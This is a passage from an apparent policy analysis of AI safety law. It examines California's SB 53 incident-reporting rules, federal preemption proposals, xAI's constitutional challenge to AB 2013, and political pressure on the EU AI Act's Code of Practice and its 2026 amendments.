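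The best reason for a federal law is that it could give a federal supervisor powers the states lack. A federal floor would provide those powers without relying entirely on one agency's willingness to use them. Its weakness is the test for whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, and a state allowed five days but covered many more kinds of incident. Each law would be stronger on one point, and someone would have to decide whether to compare them clause by clause or as a whole.

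### When a federal standard can replace a state one

SB 53 already has a milder way to avoid duplicate rules. A developer can meet its state incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that Cal OES has designated as equivalent or stricter.

A company that chooses to follow the federal standard risks violating the California act if it then breaks that standard. Suppose federal guidance set a five-day reporting deadline and a company chose to follow it. A report on day 12 would meet California's 15-day deadline, but the company could face a state penalty for missing the federal one. California could therefore enforce guidance that is voluntary at the federal level.

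The provision covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish and follow its framework, whatever federal law required. The FRONTIER Act would probably meet the standard for the kinds of incident it covers, because it counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as reportable even if nobody is hurt. But Section 9 as introduced would probably make California's reporting duty unenforceable, so a federal report would have no state duty to satisfy. The provision would be more useful if federal law set a minimum standard and let states require more.

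### xAI's suit and the constitutional arguments

Developers can also sue a state themselves. On 29 December 2025, xAI asked a federal court in California to block AB 2013, a state law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that:

- the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, because rivals could learn from the summary which data it uses;
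- it compels the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment;
- it is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its trade secrets too generally, and that the law did not require the company to give its opinions about its data. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win with better evidence.

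The trade-secret argument applies poorly to safety frameworks because SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, whereas AB 2013 has no exception for them. The confidential summaries sent to Cal OES and DIGIT are also exempt from public records requests.

A developer sued for not reporting an event like the Hugging Face attack could argue that the definition of a critical safety incident was too vague to give it fair warning. If the argument succeeded, the developer would avoid that penalty, but the rest of the act would remain in force.

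Compelled speech claims are the more serious threat. Courts usually accept a duty to publish plain facts about a product, but a framework also contains judgements, such as what level of risk is acceptable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its views on loss of control are just as contested. Judge Bernal's reasoning would not fully protect SB 53, because he relied partly on the fact that AB 2013 does not ask for opinions.

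California could reasonably answer that the social media law concerned companies' decisions about what other people may say, while SB 53 concerns tests, security and other conduct meant to prevent deaths and large losses. A court could also strike down only some of the duties. If it struck down only the duty to publish a framework, a company would still have to follow its framework, and the Attorney General could subpoena the document. But outsiders such as the Midas Project could no longer compare the company's conduct with its promises.

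### Pressure on the EU

The AI Office has faced more political pressure than legal challenge so far. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he believed discriminated against American companies. Meta refused to sign the Code, which it said went beyond the AI Act.

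European companies objected too. In July 2025, more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Mistral signed the Code despite joining this request.

The companies got part of what they wanted. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change the timetable for models, so the Commission's powers to question, test and fine model providers began on schedule in August. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office supervision of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with inspection powers that the Office still lacks over models themselves.

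The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act again to remove the powers over models. The Commission could weaken supervision much more easily, without a court's approval, by asking fewer questions or accepting thin commitments. A company can challenge a binding decision before the EU Court of Justice, but the decision stays in force unless the Court suspends it. Without a suspension, a developer ordered to open its model to evaluators has to do so while the case is pending.
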